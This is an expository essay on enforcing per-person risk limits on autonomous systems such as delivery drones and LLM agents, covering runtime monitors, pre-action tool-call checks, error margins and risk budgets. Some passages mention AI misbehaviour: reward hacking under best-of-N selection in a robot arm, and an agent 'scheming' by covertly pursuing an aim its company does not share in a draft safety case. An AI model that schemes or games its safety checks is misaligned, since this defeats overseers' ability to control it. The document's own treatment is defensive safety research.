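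In a simulated city, Ascari and colleagues compared their method with two others that used the same routines, one with no safety mechanism and one that learned under a safety constraint. On the larger of two maps, when their method learned its safety estimates during the task, it had 87% fewer violations than the first and 83% fewer than the second. When it learned them beforehand, it had almost no violations. This is good evidence that evaluating whole routines reduces harm, at least when the sensors are accurate and the safety rules are correct, as they were in the simulation. But the estimate covers only the current routine, so it ignores any danger just beyond the next intersection. It also combines all hazards into one number, so a routine that is 99.9% safe gets the same score whether the remaining risk is spread over a crowd or falls on one pedestrian.

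## Watching a running system for violations

A runtime monitor watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule or is likely to. The monitor for the drone might receive the drone's position, motor vibration readings and reports of injuries on the ground. After each observation, the monitor updates what it has stored and outputs a verdict or an estimate of the risk. Unlike a shield, it can't block or replace an action. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) makes the same distinction between a monitor, which only estimates how fair a system is, and an "enforcer", its main word for a shield, which can overwrite the system's decisions.

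An outside body can therefore run a monitor without controlling the system, and sometimes without knowing how it works. The monitor doesn't have to finish checking before each action, but it must finish early enough for somebody to respond to an alarm.

The main difficulty is that a monitor can observe whether harm occurs in a single run, but not how probable it was. If Anna is unharmed after 1,000 flights, her risk from each flight could be zero, but it could also be 500 in a million, which would still give her a 61% chance of being unharmed. If a falling part hits her on the first flight, her risk may still have been within the limit. Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands tails for the first k tosses and heads ever after. A monitor that has recorded only tails, however many, can't determine whether the long-run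 share of heads will be 0 or 100%. So a monitor needs either a world model or an assumption that makes the past a guide to the future, such as that Anna's risk is the same on every flight.

### Estimating the current risk from a model

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses the example of an aircraft that is about to land on a runway that a maintenance vehicle may cross. The aircraft's sensors report the vehicle's position with some error. The monitor must estimate the vehicle's position from the sequence of readings, and then the risk of a collision.

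The same method works for the drone. Suppose one drone in 1,000 takes off with a damaged motor. A vibration sensor gives a warning on 90% of flights with a damaged motor and on 1% of the others. Anna's risk from the rest of the flight is 50 in a million if the motor is damaged and 0.1 in a million if it isn't. At take-off, her risk is about 0.15 in a million. If the sensor then gives a warning, Bayes' rule raises the probability of damage from 0.1% to 8.3%, and the monitor calculates:

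current risk = the sum, over all states s, of P(s | observations so far) × risk from s

For Anna, this is 8.3% of 50 plus 91.7% of 0.1, or about 4.2 in a million. The flight did not necessarily break the limit, because the risk of 0.15 in a million at take-off already included the rare flights with a warning. The alarm is still useful because the drone may be able to land early.

The monitor uses the same state probabilities, together called a "belief", for every resident. Only the risk from each state differs between residents. With 1,000 states and 100,000 residents, the monitor must do 100 million multiplications after each observation to calculate every resident's risk.

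The calculation becomes harder when the model leaves some choices open. For example, the driver of the maintenance vehicle may wait or cross, and there may be no known probability for either. Junges and colleagues then take the highest risk over all the ways these choices could have gone. Each way can lead to a different belief, and they construct models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor has to track 2ⁿ beliefs. For n = 30, that is about a billion beliefs from 61 states. The monitor can't safely discard the beliefs that look harmless, because later observations can turn any one of them into the belief with the highest risk. It can't safely round small probabilities down to zero either, because there is no limit to the error this can cause.

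They avoid the long list of beliefs as follows:

1. Copy the model once for each observation so far, so that a path through the copies records the time as well as the state.
2. Send every path that conflicts with an observation back to the start.
3. From each state in the last copy, go to "harm" with a probability equal to the risk from that state, and otherwise to "safe".
4. Use a linear program to find the highest possible probability of reaching "harm".

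Sending a path back to the start has the same effect as discarding it and trying again, so the result is the risk given what the monitor has observed. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of observations. In tests on models with 1,001 to 377,101 states, an exact solver took 0.14 seconds or less on average to process an observation, excluding runs that exceeded a limit of one second per observation. On one airport model, only 11 of the exact solver's 50 runs stayed within the limit for 500 observations, though an approximate solver completed all 50.

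This method takes a lot of computation for a per-person limit, because the choices that are worst for Anna may not be worst for Ben. The monitor has to solve a separate linear program for each resident. At 0.01 seconds each, 100,000 residents take about 17 minutes per observation. A single list of beliefs would work for every resident, but it can be exponentially long.

These methods all require a model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn one from simulated runs. Like the interval MDPs described earlier, the learned model has a range for each transition probability, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. In a test with two robots that could collide, a monitor that treated the observed frequencies as exact underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, though usually only slightly.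 The monitor with ranges almost always overestimated the risk, which is the safer error.

The difference was larger in a model with regions that the system rarely enters. There, the monitor without ranges sometimes rated a high risk as low. A per-person limit of one in a million mostly concerns such rare situations, so the ranges are probably worth the extra computing time, which in one example raised the time per estimate from 1.8 to 20 milliseconds. On the largest models, however, every learned monitor's estimates were far from correct, perhaps because violations were much rarer in those models.

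### Collecting statistics over time

A monitor without a world model can count. Cano and colleagues describe one for coin tosses that stores only the share of heads so far. With harm to Anna in place of heads, it updates this share R after flight t as follows:

Rₜ = (xₜ + (t − 1) × Rₜ₋₁) / t

Here xₜ is 1 if the flight harmed her and 0 if it didn't. Keeping a share for each of the 100,000 residents takes less than a megabyte of memory, but there is too little data. By the earlier formula for samples without harm, it takes about three million flights to show with 95% confidence that Anna's risk is below one in a million. At 1,000 flights a year, that is 3,000 years. If she has 500 neighbors who all have exactly the same risk, and no accident can hit two of them, pooling their records reduces the number to 6,000 flights, or six years. If their risks differ, the pooled figure is only their average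 risk.

A monitor that reports a new estimate after every observation has many chances to be wrong. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees for intervals that should contain the true value. If a monitor is pointwise sound, its interval contains the true value with, say, 95% probability at any given time, but over a long enough run it can be almost certain to be wrong at least once. If a monitor is uniformly sound, there is a 95% probability that all its intervals contain the true value, however long it runs. Anyone who plans to act on the first alarm needs uniform soundness, because a false alarm could come at any time.

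The second guarantee requires wider intervals. Suppose a monitor has recorded 10,000 independent flights and estimates the share that stray from their route. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence at that moment. To cover all times, the monitor can allow an error probability of 0.05 / (t(t + 1)) after each flight t, since these add up to 0.05. The margin after 10,000 flights is then 3.3 percentage points. Henzinger and colleagues use more refined methods that give tight intervals even when successive observations are dependent.

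In tests on simulated bank loans and college admissions, the monitors take less than a millisecond per update. They track quantities such as the difference between two groups in the probability of getting a loan. The guarantees assume that the system behaves like a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, and that its unknown transition probabilities don't change. If the monitor receives only part of the state, it also needs a bound on how quickly the system settles into a steady pattern, and the system must already have settled.

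However, decisions can change the people they affect. A bank might approve eligible applicants from two groups at the same rate, but if one group defaults more often, its average credit score falls and the gap between the groups widens. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that tracks this gap as it changes. The monitor needs to know how much each event changes a group's average, but not the bank's policy or how likely people are to repay. For example, a repayment that raises one person's score by a point raises the average of a group of 1,000 by 0.001. This requirement is reasonable for credit scores, which follow known rules, but it would be much harder to say how much each flight changes a resident's risk.

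### Comparing each person with past cases

Some rules about individuals compare people with one another. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. It doesn't limit anyone's risk of harm, but it does apply to every person, and there are good measurements of what it costs to monitor. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present Clemont, a tool that raises an alarm when two similar cases have led to different decisions. In symbols, for every pair of cases i and j so far:

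if distance(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then distance(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ

Here x is the information about a person, z is the decision, and ε and δ are the thresholds for similarity. If Anna and Ben apply for the same loan with nearly the same income, age and debts, and the bank approves only Ben, Clemont flags the pair.

A monitor can compare approval rates between two groups by storing only four numbers, the counts of applicants and approvals in each group. It can discard each applicant's record after updating the counts. Clemont has to keep every past case because the next applicant might resemble any of them.

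Gupta and colleagues turn the task into a standard problem called fixed-radius nearest neighbor search. They treat each case as a point. If the decisions in two cases differ by more than δ, the distance between the cases is the distance between the two people. Otherwise, it is infinite. A new case then violates the rule exactly when some past case lies within distance ε of it.

The simplest method compares the new case with every past one. With n past cases and d features per case, this takes about d × n steps. For 20 features and a million past cases, that is 20 million steps for the next applicant, and checking all million applicants as they arrived would have taken about ten trillion. Clemont also offers three faster indexes:

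- A k-d tree repeatedly divides the cases into two halves, so that a search can skip regions that are too far away. It takes about d × n^(1 − 1/d) steps, plus d steps for each similar case it finds. For a million cases with two features, n^(1 − 1/d) is 1,000. With 20 features it is about 500,000, so most of the advantage is gone.
- A sorted list gives each case a single key, chosen so that two cases whose keys differ by more than ε must be more than ε apart. The monitor discards all cases with distant keys and compares the new case with the rest.
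- The third index divides the space of cases into boxes of width ε. It uses a binary decision diagram, a compact way of storing a yes-or-no function, to look up whether the new case's box or any neighboring box contains a past case. If none does, there is no violation. If only the new case's own box does, every case in it is close enough to count. If a neighboring box contains cases, the monitor compares them one by one.

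New cases are hard to add to the first two indexes, so Clemont puts recent cases in a small buffer, searches it case by case, and rebuilds the index from time to time. When "similar" means that every feature differs by at most ε, Clemont can also divide the features among several processors. Each processor finds the cases that are close in its features, and the violations are the cases that appear on every processor's list.

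These are some of the times Gupta and colleagues measured with k-d trees:

| Data | Largest model monitored | Features per case | Cases | Time per decision | With 16 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 366 million parameters | 3,100 | 20,000 | 6.09 ms | 1.87 ms |
| Large images (ImageNet) | 198 million parameters | 150,500 | 10,000 | 37.73 s | 0.62 s |

The size of the model has little effect on how much computation Clemont needs, because Clemont uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The number of features has a large effect, and the large images also needed 75 gigabytes of memory with one thread. On these fairly short sequences, comparing every case one by one was faster than using any of the indexes.

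The systems in the tests that made decisions about people were tiny, with at most about 5,000 parameters. Clemont flagged between 0 and 55.4% of the decisions made by models without fairness training. On three standard datasets of 1,000 to 48,800 people, a k-d tree took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds per decision, so checking individual fairness for tens of thousands of people is already practical. A separate test with 10.5 million physics records suggests that checking much longer sequences is practical too, at least with 12 or 24 features.

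Approximate indexes can be faster still. In *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Andoni, Haris and colleagues (2026) analyze indexes that may return a case up to c times as far away as the one requested. For yes-or-no features and c = 2, the number of steps grows roughly with the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million cases. But these indexes use random choices and can miss a similar case. An ordinary one is very likely to be right for any given person but may fail for someone. Making it right for every possible person at once, with 99% probability, takes about d times as much memory.

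Even an exact search can only prove that a system isn't individually fair, which it does by flagging one pair. After a run with no flags, the system might still treat the next two similar people differently. Gupta and colleagues prove this by taking a system whose run had no flags and changing its decisions about people who didn't appear in that run, which makes the system unfair without changing the record.

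People who resemble no other applicant therefore get the least protection. If Anna is the only applicant with her combination of age, income and medical history, Clemont has nobody to compare her with and never flags her case. It also can't flag an unfair refusal until somebody similar gets a better decision, which may be years later, so it would never flag a bank that refused everyone.

### Checks on AI agents before they act

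AI agents built on language models act by calling tools, for example to run code, send an email or transfer money. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes checks before a tool call, monitors during execution and inspections afterwards. The checks before a call serve partly as monitors and partly as shields, because they assess what the agent is doing and many can also stop it.

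The check in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is typical. A language model receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "block". If it doesn't return an answer in time, the software blocks the call. The drone might treat unfinished checks with the same caution.

Other checks apply written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. In tests, rules like these stopped more than 90% of unsafe code and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. When a language model wrote the household rules, 96% of the actions they flagged were unsafe, but they missed 29% of the unsafe actions.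 Written rules can cover only the dangers that whoever wrote them thought to include. In *VIGIL* (2026), a language model translates rules from ordinary language into logic for a solver to check.

Learned checks can recognize dangers that nobody has written down. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on pairs of runs that are identical up to one step, where only one continues safely. The model judged individual steps correctly 95.7% of the time on one benchmark and 73.8% on another. LlamaGuard3, an older and simpler filter, scored 82.2% on the second benchmark. So the 95.7% may be a poor predictor of how well the model would do on a new kind of task.

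Even a check that is right 95.7% of the time can leave a person's risk far above a limit of one in a million. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 would seriously harm a certain customer, and the check is equally accurate on harmful and harmless calls. The customer's remaining risk is 43 in a million per call. Only about one alarm in 46 is genuine, so reviewers may stop taking the alarms seriously.

*NEXUS* (2026) calculates a risk score from nine features of the agent's plan. The calculation is extremely fast, but it can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one if both lead to the same sequence of tool calls. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) is slower and chooses between carrying out the tool call, refusing it and asking the user a question.

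Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, forecast danger several steps ahead. They describe the agent's situation by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, they estimate how likely each situation is to follow another:

P(j follows i) = (number of times j followed i + 1) / (number of visits to i + number of situations that could follow i)

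The monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In household tests, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, unsafe behavior fell by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning.

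In simulated driving, a threshold that caused no false alarms gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation. In one of the seven scenarios, though, two of the three thresholds gave only 0.01 seconds of warning, less than the monitor's delay.

These forecasts are too coarse to check a very low limit. Because of the added 1 in the formula, a transition that never occurred in 1,000 visits still gets a probability of about one in 1,000. In the driving tests, the researchers left out this correction, so anything that never happened in the 30 recorded runs per scenario got a probability of zero. They acknowledge that 30 runs are far too few to certify the model.

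The delays vary by a factor of several thousand:

| Check | Method | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *NEXUS* | Score from nine features | 0.2 ms |
| *AgentSpec* | Written rules | A few ms |
| *ProbGuard* | Forecast | Under 50 ms (household), about 100 ms (driving) |
| LlamaGuard3, as timed in *SAFETY SENTRY* | Trained language model | 0.15 s |
| *VIGIL* | Translated rules and a solver | 0.27 s, plus about 4 s for a translation that the software can reuse |
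| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Language model that can ask questions | 1.57 s |

In the tests of *SAFETY SENTRY*, the agent itself took 3.75 seconds per step, so most of these delays are acceptable for office work. For a drone with half a second to choose among 50 routes, only the first two would be fast enough to check each route in turn.

None of these checks keeps a record for each person. Zheng and colleagues label types of risk, and *ProbGuard* uses a single "unsafe" label. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* groups household tests into categories such as "human injury" and "property damage", regardless of who is injured. The rules in *AgentSpec* come closest, since they can refer to a family member or a pedestrian. A developer could extend them with a running total of risk for each customer or patient, but the software would have to work out who each tool call affects.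 That is easy for a bank transfer, which has a named recipient, but much harder for an order that uses up a region's supply of an antibiotic.

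## How errors and risks add up

A running total for each person matters because errors and risks both accumulate. A check that is right 99% of the time can become unreliable when a planner submits 50 routes to it. A risk that is tiny on one flight may be substantial over a year of flights.

### Leaving a margin

Suppose the software's estimate of Anna's risk can be too low by as much as ε. To keep her true risk at or below p, the software must compare the estimate with p − ε instead of p:

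if estimate ≤ p − ε, then true risk ≤ estimate + ε ≤ p

If ε is 0.3 in a million, a route passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.7 in a million. As a result, the software rejects some routes that are within the limit. If the estimate can also be too high by the same amount, the software may reject any route on which Anna's true risk is above 0.4 in a million.

When ε exceeds p, the threshold is negative and no route can pass, because no estimate is below zero. A method accurate to within one in 100,000 is therefore useless for checking a limit of one in a million. Errors proportional to the risk are easier to handle. If the estimate can be too low by a factor of three, the software tests against p/3, which is strict but still allows some routes.

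Margins can be large even when the limit is not especially low. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, compare 17 rules for sending notifications from an app that helps people drink less. They want the probability that a user's notifications exceed a budget to stay below a tolerance. Their margin, which covers all the rules at once, is:

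δ = √(ln(2G/η) / 2n)

Here G is the number of rules, n is the number of people in the data, and η is the permitted probability that the margin is too small for at least one rule. With 349 people and η at 5%, δ is about 0.10. A rule that passes at a tolerance of 20% is therefore only guaranteed to stay below about 30%. To guarantee 20%, the rule would have to pass at a tolerance of about 10%. The formula has the same form as the Hoeffding margin described earlier, so it is just as impractical for a limit of one in a million.

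If a check depends on several estimates, each one uses up part of the tolerance. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives the example of a 5% tolerance and four estimates, each with a 1% chance of failing, which leaves 1%. A fifth such estimate would leave nothing. When the remaining tolerance is very low, the method may revert to standard care.

A margin also has to cover the kind of error that actually occurs. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests a simulated planner that steers around a forbidden area. Random errors in the estimated distances made the planner too cautious, and it stopped short of its goal. When the distances were exact but the planner's model of its own speed was wrong by 80%, it planned a safe path but then cut through the forbidden area.

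### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose the check has a 1% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe route, and all 50 candidates are unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one route is approved is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The chance of choosing an unsafe route is still about 39% if one of the 50 is safe but slower than the rest, because a planner that picks the fastest approved route chooses an unsafe one whenever one is approved. Confidence of 99% in the check of each route therefore gives only about 61% confidence in the planner's choice.

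Picking the route with the lowest estimated risk has a similar problem, because the lowest estimate is often too low. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) discusses the general effect, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose every route gives Anna a true risk of 1.2 in a million, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a million. A single estimate falls below the limit about 2% of the time, but the lowest of 50 does so 68% of the time.

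Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, observed this in a simulated robot arm. An AI model proposes several short movements, and a simulator predicts the result of each. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as noise of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects. One of their selection rules, much like the drone's, discards every movement with a predicted safety violation and then picks the one that makes the most progress. When they applied this rule to the same saved situations, the chosen movement actually violated a constraint in 95 decisions with five candidate movements and in 161 decisions with 75.

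In the main experiment, the robot picked the movement with the best combined score for safety and progress. Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidate movements from one to 75 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed most of the benefit. In one group of human-safety tasks, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates went from 30 to 75. This evidence is weaker because Khattar and colleagues selected the group for showing the effect strongly, and each figure comes from 50 runs. Choosing randomly among high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations somewhat.

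The standard correction is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. To keep the probability of approving any unsafe route at or below α, the software allows each of the 50 routes an error probability of α/50:

P(at least one unsafe route passes) ≤ 50 × α/50 = α

This holds even if the errors are correlated. For a town of N residents, the number of simulated flights per route rises from ln(N/α)/p to ln(50N/α)/p, which at 95% confidence is a modest increase from 14.5 million to 18.4 million. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses corrections of this type to choose settings for prediction software, so that, with high confidence, every setting it approves is within the risk limit.

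The software can avoid the correction by testing routes in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe route can then pass only if the first unsafe route in the order passes, which happens with probability at most α. However, one false refusal early in the order prevents the software from testing any later routes. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses this method to test progressively larger sets of recommendations.

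### Planners that learn from the check

Dividing by 50 is enough if the planner chooses its 50 candidates before the software simulates any flights. But a planner may adjust a route repeatedly, keeping each change that lowers the estimated risk. If the software tests every version on the same simulated flights, the planner can end up with a route that merely happens to avoid the accidents in that sample.

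If a route has 20 legs with two options for each, there are about a million possible routes. The planner may try only 50 of them, but which 50 it tries depends on the results, so the correction has to cover every route it might have tried. The permitted error is then about α/1,000,000, and the software needs 28.4 million flights per route. With 100 legs, it needs about 84 million. If routes can vary continuously, there is no finite number of routes to divide α by. Kim and Jang note that their guarantee covers only a finite set of candidates, and that extending it to a larger set would require a measure of that set's complexity.

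Simulating new flights for each version deals with chance errors, and α/50 is then enough for 50 versions. It doesn't correct errors in the world model, which affect every sample. If the model leaves out the gusts between two towers, a planner looking for low-risk routes may send the drone between them. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that aggressive optimization moves a system's choices away from the regions where its estimates are reliable.

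A margin protects against this only if ε covers the error on every route the planner could reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such a bound from an error that merely appears small on tested examples. If the bound does hold everywhere, the planner can search as hard as it likes. When it picks the route with the lowest estimate:

true risk of chosen route ≤ its estimate + ε ≤ estimate for safest route + ε ≤ true risk of safest route + 2ε

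### Repeated flights and risk budgets

As calculated earlier, 1,000 flights a year at the per-flight limit give a resident a yearly risk of about one in a thousand. Over 50 years, the risk is about 5%, even though no flight exceeds the limit.

How large a risk appears therefore depends on the definition of the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, make this point about the European Union's main AI law, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. The probability that one interaction with an AI system causes harm may be very low, while the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across people and over time. In the drone's town, if everyone is at the limit and harms are independent, the probabilities are:

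| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given flight kills Anna | One in a million |
| Some flight kills Anna this year | About one in a thousand |
| A given flight kills somebody | About 9.5% |
| Some flight kills somebody this year | Practically certain |

A per-person limit concerns the first two rows, but it has to specify which one.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation that suits them. The law leaves companies to make many of these assessments themselves. For example, if Anna's risk is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 in a million, a company could use the lower figure and pass. It could also collect very little data, because a harm that nobody has seen yet has an observed frequency of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

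A risk budget sets a total risk for a period and divides it among the flights. If Anna's limit is one in a million per year, 1,000 flights can each have a risk of one in a billion. Checking this by sampling takes 14.5 billion simulated flights per route instead of 14.5 million. With a running tally like those in shields, the software can give more of the budget to flights that need it, as long as the total stays within the limit. The tally also has to include the margins. If each estimate needs a margin of 0.3 in a million, the margins for four flights would exceed Anna's whole yearly budget.

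A budget can also run out. If the drone has used up Anna's by October, it can't make any flight that adds to her risk until January, even to deliver urgent medicine. An operator can keep part of the budget in reserve for such cases, but then has to refuse more of the ordinary flights earlier in the year.

### Dividing a budget among causes and companies

A person's risk budget also has to cover all hazards combined. If separate checks limit Anna's risk from crashes, falling parcels and battery fires to one in a million each, her total risk can be as high as three in a million.

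Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide a budget by cause in a draft safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The target is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable harm includes any death. They allocate 1 in 20,000 to harm involving human malice and 1 in 20,000 to everything else. The second half covers mistakes and scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues an aim the company does not share:

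1/20,000 (malice) + 1/40,000 (scheming) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) = 1/10,000

The rule assigns every harm scenario to exactly one branch, with mixed cases going to the branch for their dominant cause. It has not yet been tested on mixed cases. Counting a scenario twice would only make the total too cautious, but leaving one out would make it too low. A scenario could be left out if, for example, a resentful employee encouraged the agent to hide a flaw, and the teams working on malice and scheming each assumed the other had covered it.

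The draft also shows how easy it is to use the same allowance twice. Barrett and colleagues split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm from the agent's direct actions on the company's systems. They have not set allocations for these two, but the claim about the code already uses the full 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming. If direct actions had the same allowance, the total risk would be 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the 1-in-10,000 target. They list the lack of a derivation for that target as an open problem, and they describe the case as a work in progress, intended to support a decision about further investment rather than deployment.

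Several companies can each comply with a limit and still exceed it together. If ten drone operators each fly over Anna's house 1,000 times a year at the limit, her yearly risk is about 1%. The American per-launch limit also allows risk to add up this way. A regulator could give each operator a tenth of a yearly risk budget, but operators that rarely fly over Anna would waste their shares. A shared register, in which operators reserve part of each resident's budget before a flight, would waste less. But all the operators would need to estimate risk in the same way, or a company whose model underestimates risk could fly more often for the same recorded risk.

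### The same problem in ethics

Some moral theories prohibit certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good they would do. Because people are rarely certain what their acts will involve, a natural version of such a theory prohibits an act only if its probability of breaking the rule exceeds a threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object that several acts can each fall below the threshold even though the probability that at least one of them breaks the rule exceeds it.

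*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) describes a case in which two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but not one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose he may act only if the probability of killing an innocent skier is at most 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so shooting both is impermissible.

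In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer that the problem disappears if the prohibition depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier can object to the risk the other faces. A per-person limit has the same structure, since it never adds up risks to different people.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, replies that the conflict returns when two acts endanger the same person. He grants that this is rarer, but it is routine for a drone operator whose routes pass over the same houses every day. He also objects that a 10% limit would forbid a soldier to end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but would let him end it by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people, because each resident's risk would be exactly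 10%. Huemer would rather give up absolute prohibitions and weigh each risk by its probability. The cities example is also a good argument for adding a collective limit to the per-person one.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to a person's whole series of acts. Huemer objects that a justice system that holds millions of trials is almost certain to punish someone innocent, however careful the juries are. And if jurors had to count only their own past verdicts, one jury could convict at 95% certainty while another needed 99% because it had already risked a wrongful conviction. This objection is strong against a budget for each person who imposes risks, but weaker against a budget for the risks Anna faces from everyone. Under Anna's budget, an operator may have to cancel a flight because of risks other companies imposed on her earlier, but this follows from limiting her total risk.

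Tarsney would judge each choice on its own, so a series of permissible acts is also permissible. He finds it implausible that someone could be forbidden to take a risk merely because she has used up her "moral risk budget". A drawback of his view is that someone who could save ten people by taking a 1% risk of killing an innocent person could do so 1,000 times, even though she would almost certainly kill at least one. For the drone, his view would mean accepting the yearly risk of one in a thousand.

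This view has some merit. By December, Anna has survived the year's earlier flights, and the next one is no more dangerous to her than the first was in January. Lazar (2016) raises a similar question in *Anton's Game* about the moral significance of sunk costs in repeated decisions. I think the best answer is that a yearly budget limits a plan for the whole year, which the operator must choose before knowing how the flights will turn out.

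Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the difficulty affects every rule that judges an act by comparing its risk with a fixed threshold. If such a rule permits some risks and forbids others, enough permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one, so the verdict depends on whether the acts are described separately or together. Rules that compare the available acts can avoid this. For example, the drone could always choose the route with the lowest maximum individual risk, but it would then accept any risk, however high, if every other route were worse. Lee-Stronach also mentions fixing the level at which the rule describes acts, as a yearly limit does.

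### When the check runs out of time

If the half second ends before the software has finished checking any route, the software can refuse to fly, act on its best estimate so far, or take a fallback action it prepared earlier.

Refusing is fine if the drone is on the ground and the parcel can wait. But if the drone is carrying a defibrillator to a man whose heart has stopped, and delivery would raise his chance of survival by ten percentage points, refusing raises his risk of death by 100,000 times the amount that the flight may impose on any resident. A limit that covers only harm caused by the flight does not count this loss. To include it, the software would have to treat refusal as another action with its own risks, and then possibly no action would pass.

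A moving vehicle that rejects every new plan must still do something. The robot in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) brakes if it can't find a new plan in time, and stays still until it does. Stopping works well in an empty corridor but less well on a highway. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe maneuver can itself provoke a collision if other people don't follow the rules. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when no trajectory passes its check, but the braking doesn't have to pass that check, so its safety is less assured.

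If a check runs out of time, the system can still act on the best estimate so far, but without the stated confidence. After one million simulated flights instead of 14.5 million, a resident whose risk is twice the limit still has about a 14% chance of being unharmed in all of them. Checks are also most likely to run out of time in complicated situations, where a rough estimate is least reliable. Partial results are safer if they are upper bounds, since these can remain valid when the calculation stops early.

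A prepared fallback can avoid both problems. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a method for cars that works as follows:

1. Start with a fallback plan that has passed the check.
2. Search for a better plan that also leads to a checked fallback at the next step.
3. If the search succeeds in time, follow the new plan and store its fallback.
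4. Otherwise, carry out the stored fallback.

The car always has a checked fallback because it keeps each one until it has checked another. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same approach and states that the car must start in a safe state and that its calculation of where other road users could go must be exact or too broad. In practice, the calculation assumes that other road users obey traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

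The design of the fallback affects how often the car needs it. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer to bring the car to a safe state, so the car has to predict further ahead and will reject more plans. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three fallbacks for a planner that runs out of time: the latest partial solution that passes a safety check, the remaining valid part of the previous plan, or a safe stop that a separate controller computes in parallel.

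The methods that store a checked fallback try to rule out collisions completely, within their assumptions. If the drone's limit allows some risk, the software has to include the fallback in the calculation:

total risk = risk without the fallback + probability of using the fallback × risk from the fallback

Suppose Anna lives beside the field where the drone makes emergency landings. The rest of the flight gives her a risk of 0.7 in a million. The drone uses the fallback on 4% of flights, and each emergency landing gives her a risk of 5 in a million. Her total risk per flight is 0.9 in a million, which is within the limit. But if the check runs out of time mainly during storms, when a landing gives her a risk of 20 in a million, the total is 1.5 in a million and the route should fail. Even in good weather, 1,000 flights a year would mean about 40 emergency landings beside her house, and those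 landings alone would give her a yearly risk of one in 5,000.

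## What an approximate guarantee still promises each person

The drone's operator might like to publish a simple promise: "In the real world, every resident's risk from a flight is at most one in a million, and it will stay that way." None of the checks so far supports that sentence as it stands. Each one changes some of its words, and the changes determine who loses protection:

| Method | What the operator can truthfully say | Who may lose protection |
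|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | In our model, every resident's risk is at most p | Anyone in danger from something the model omits |
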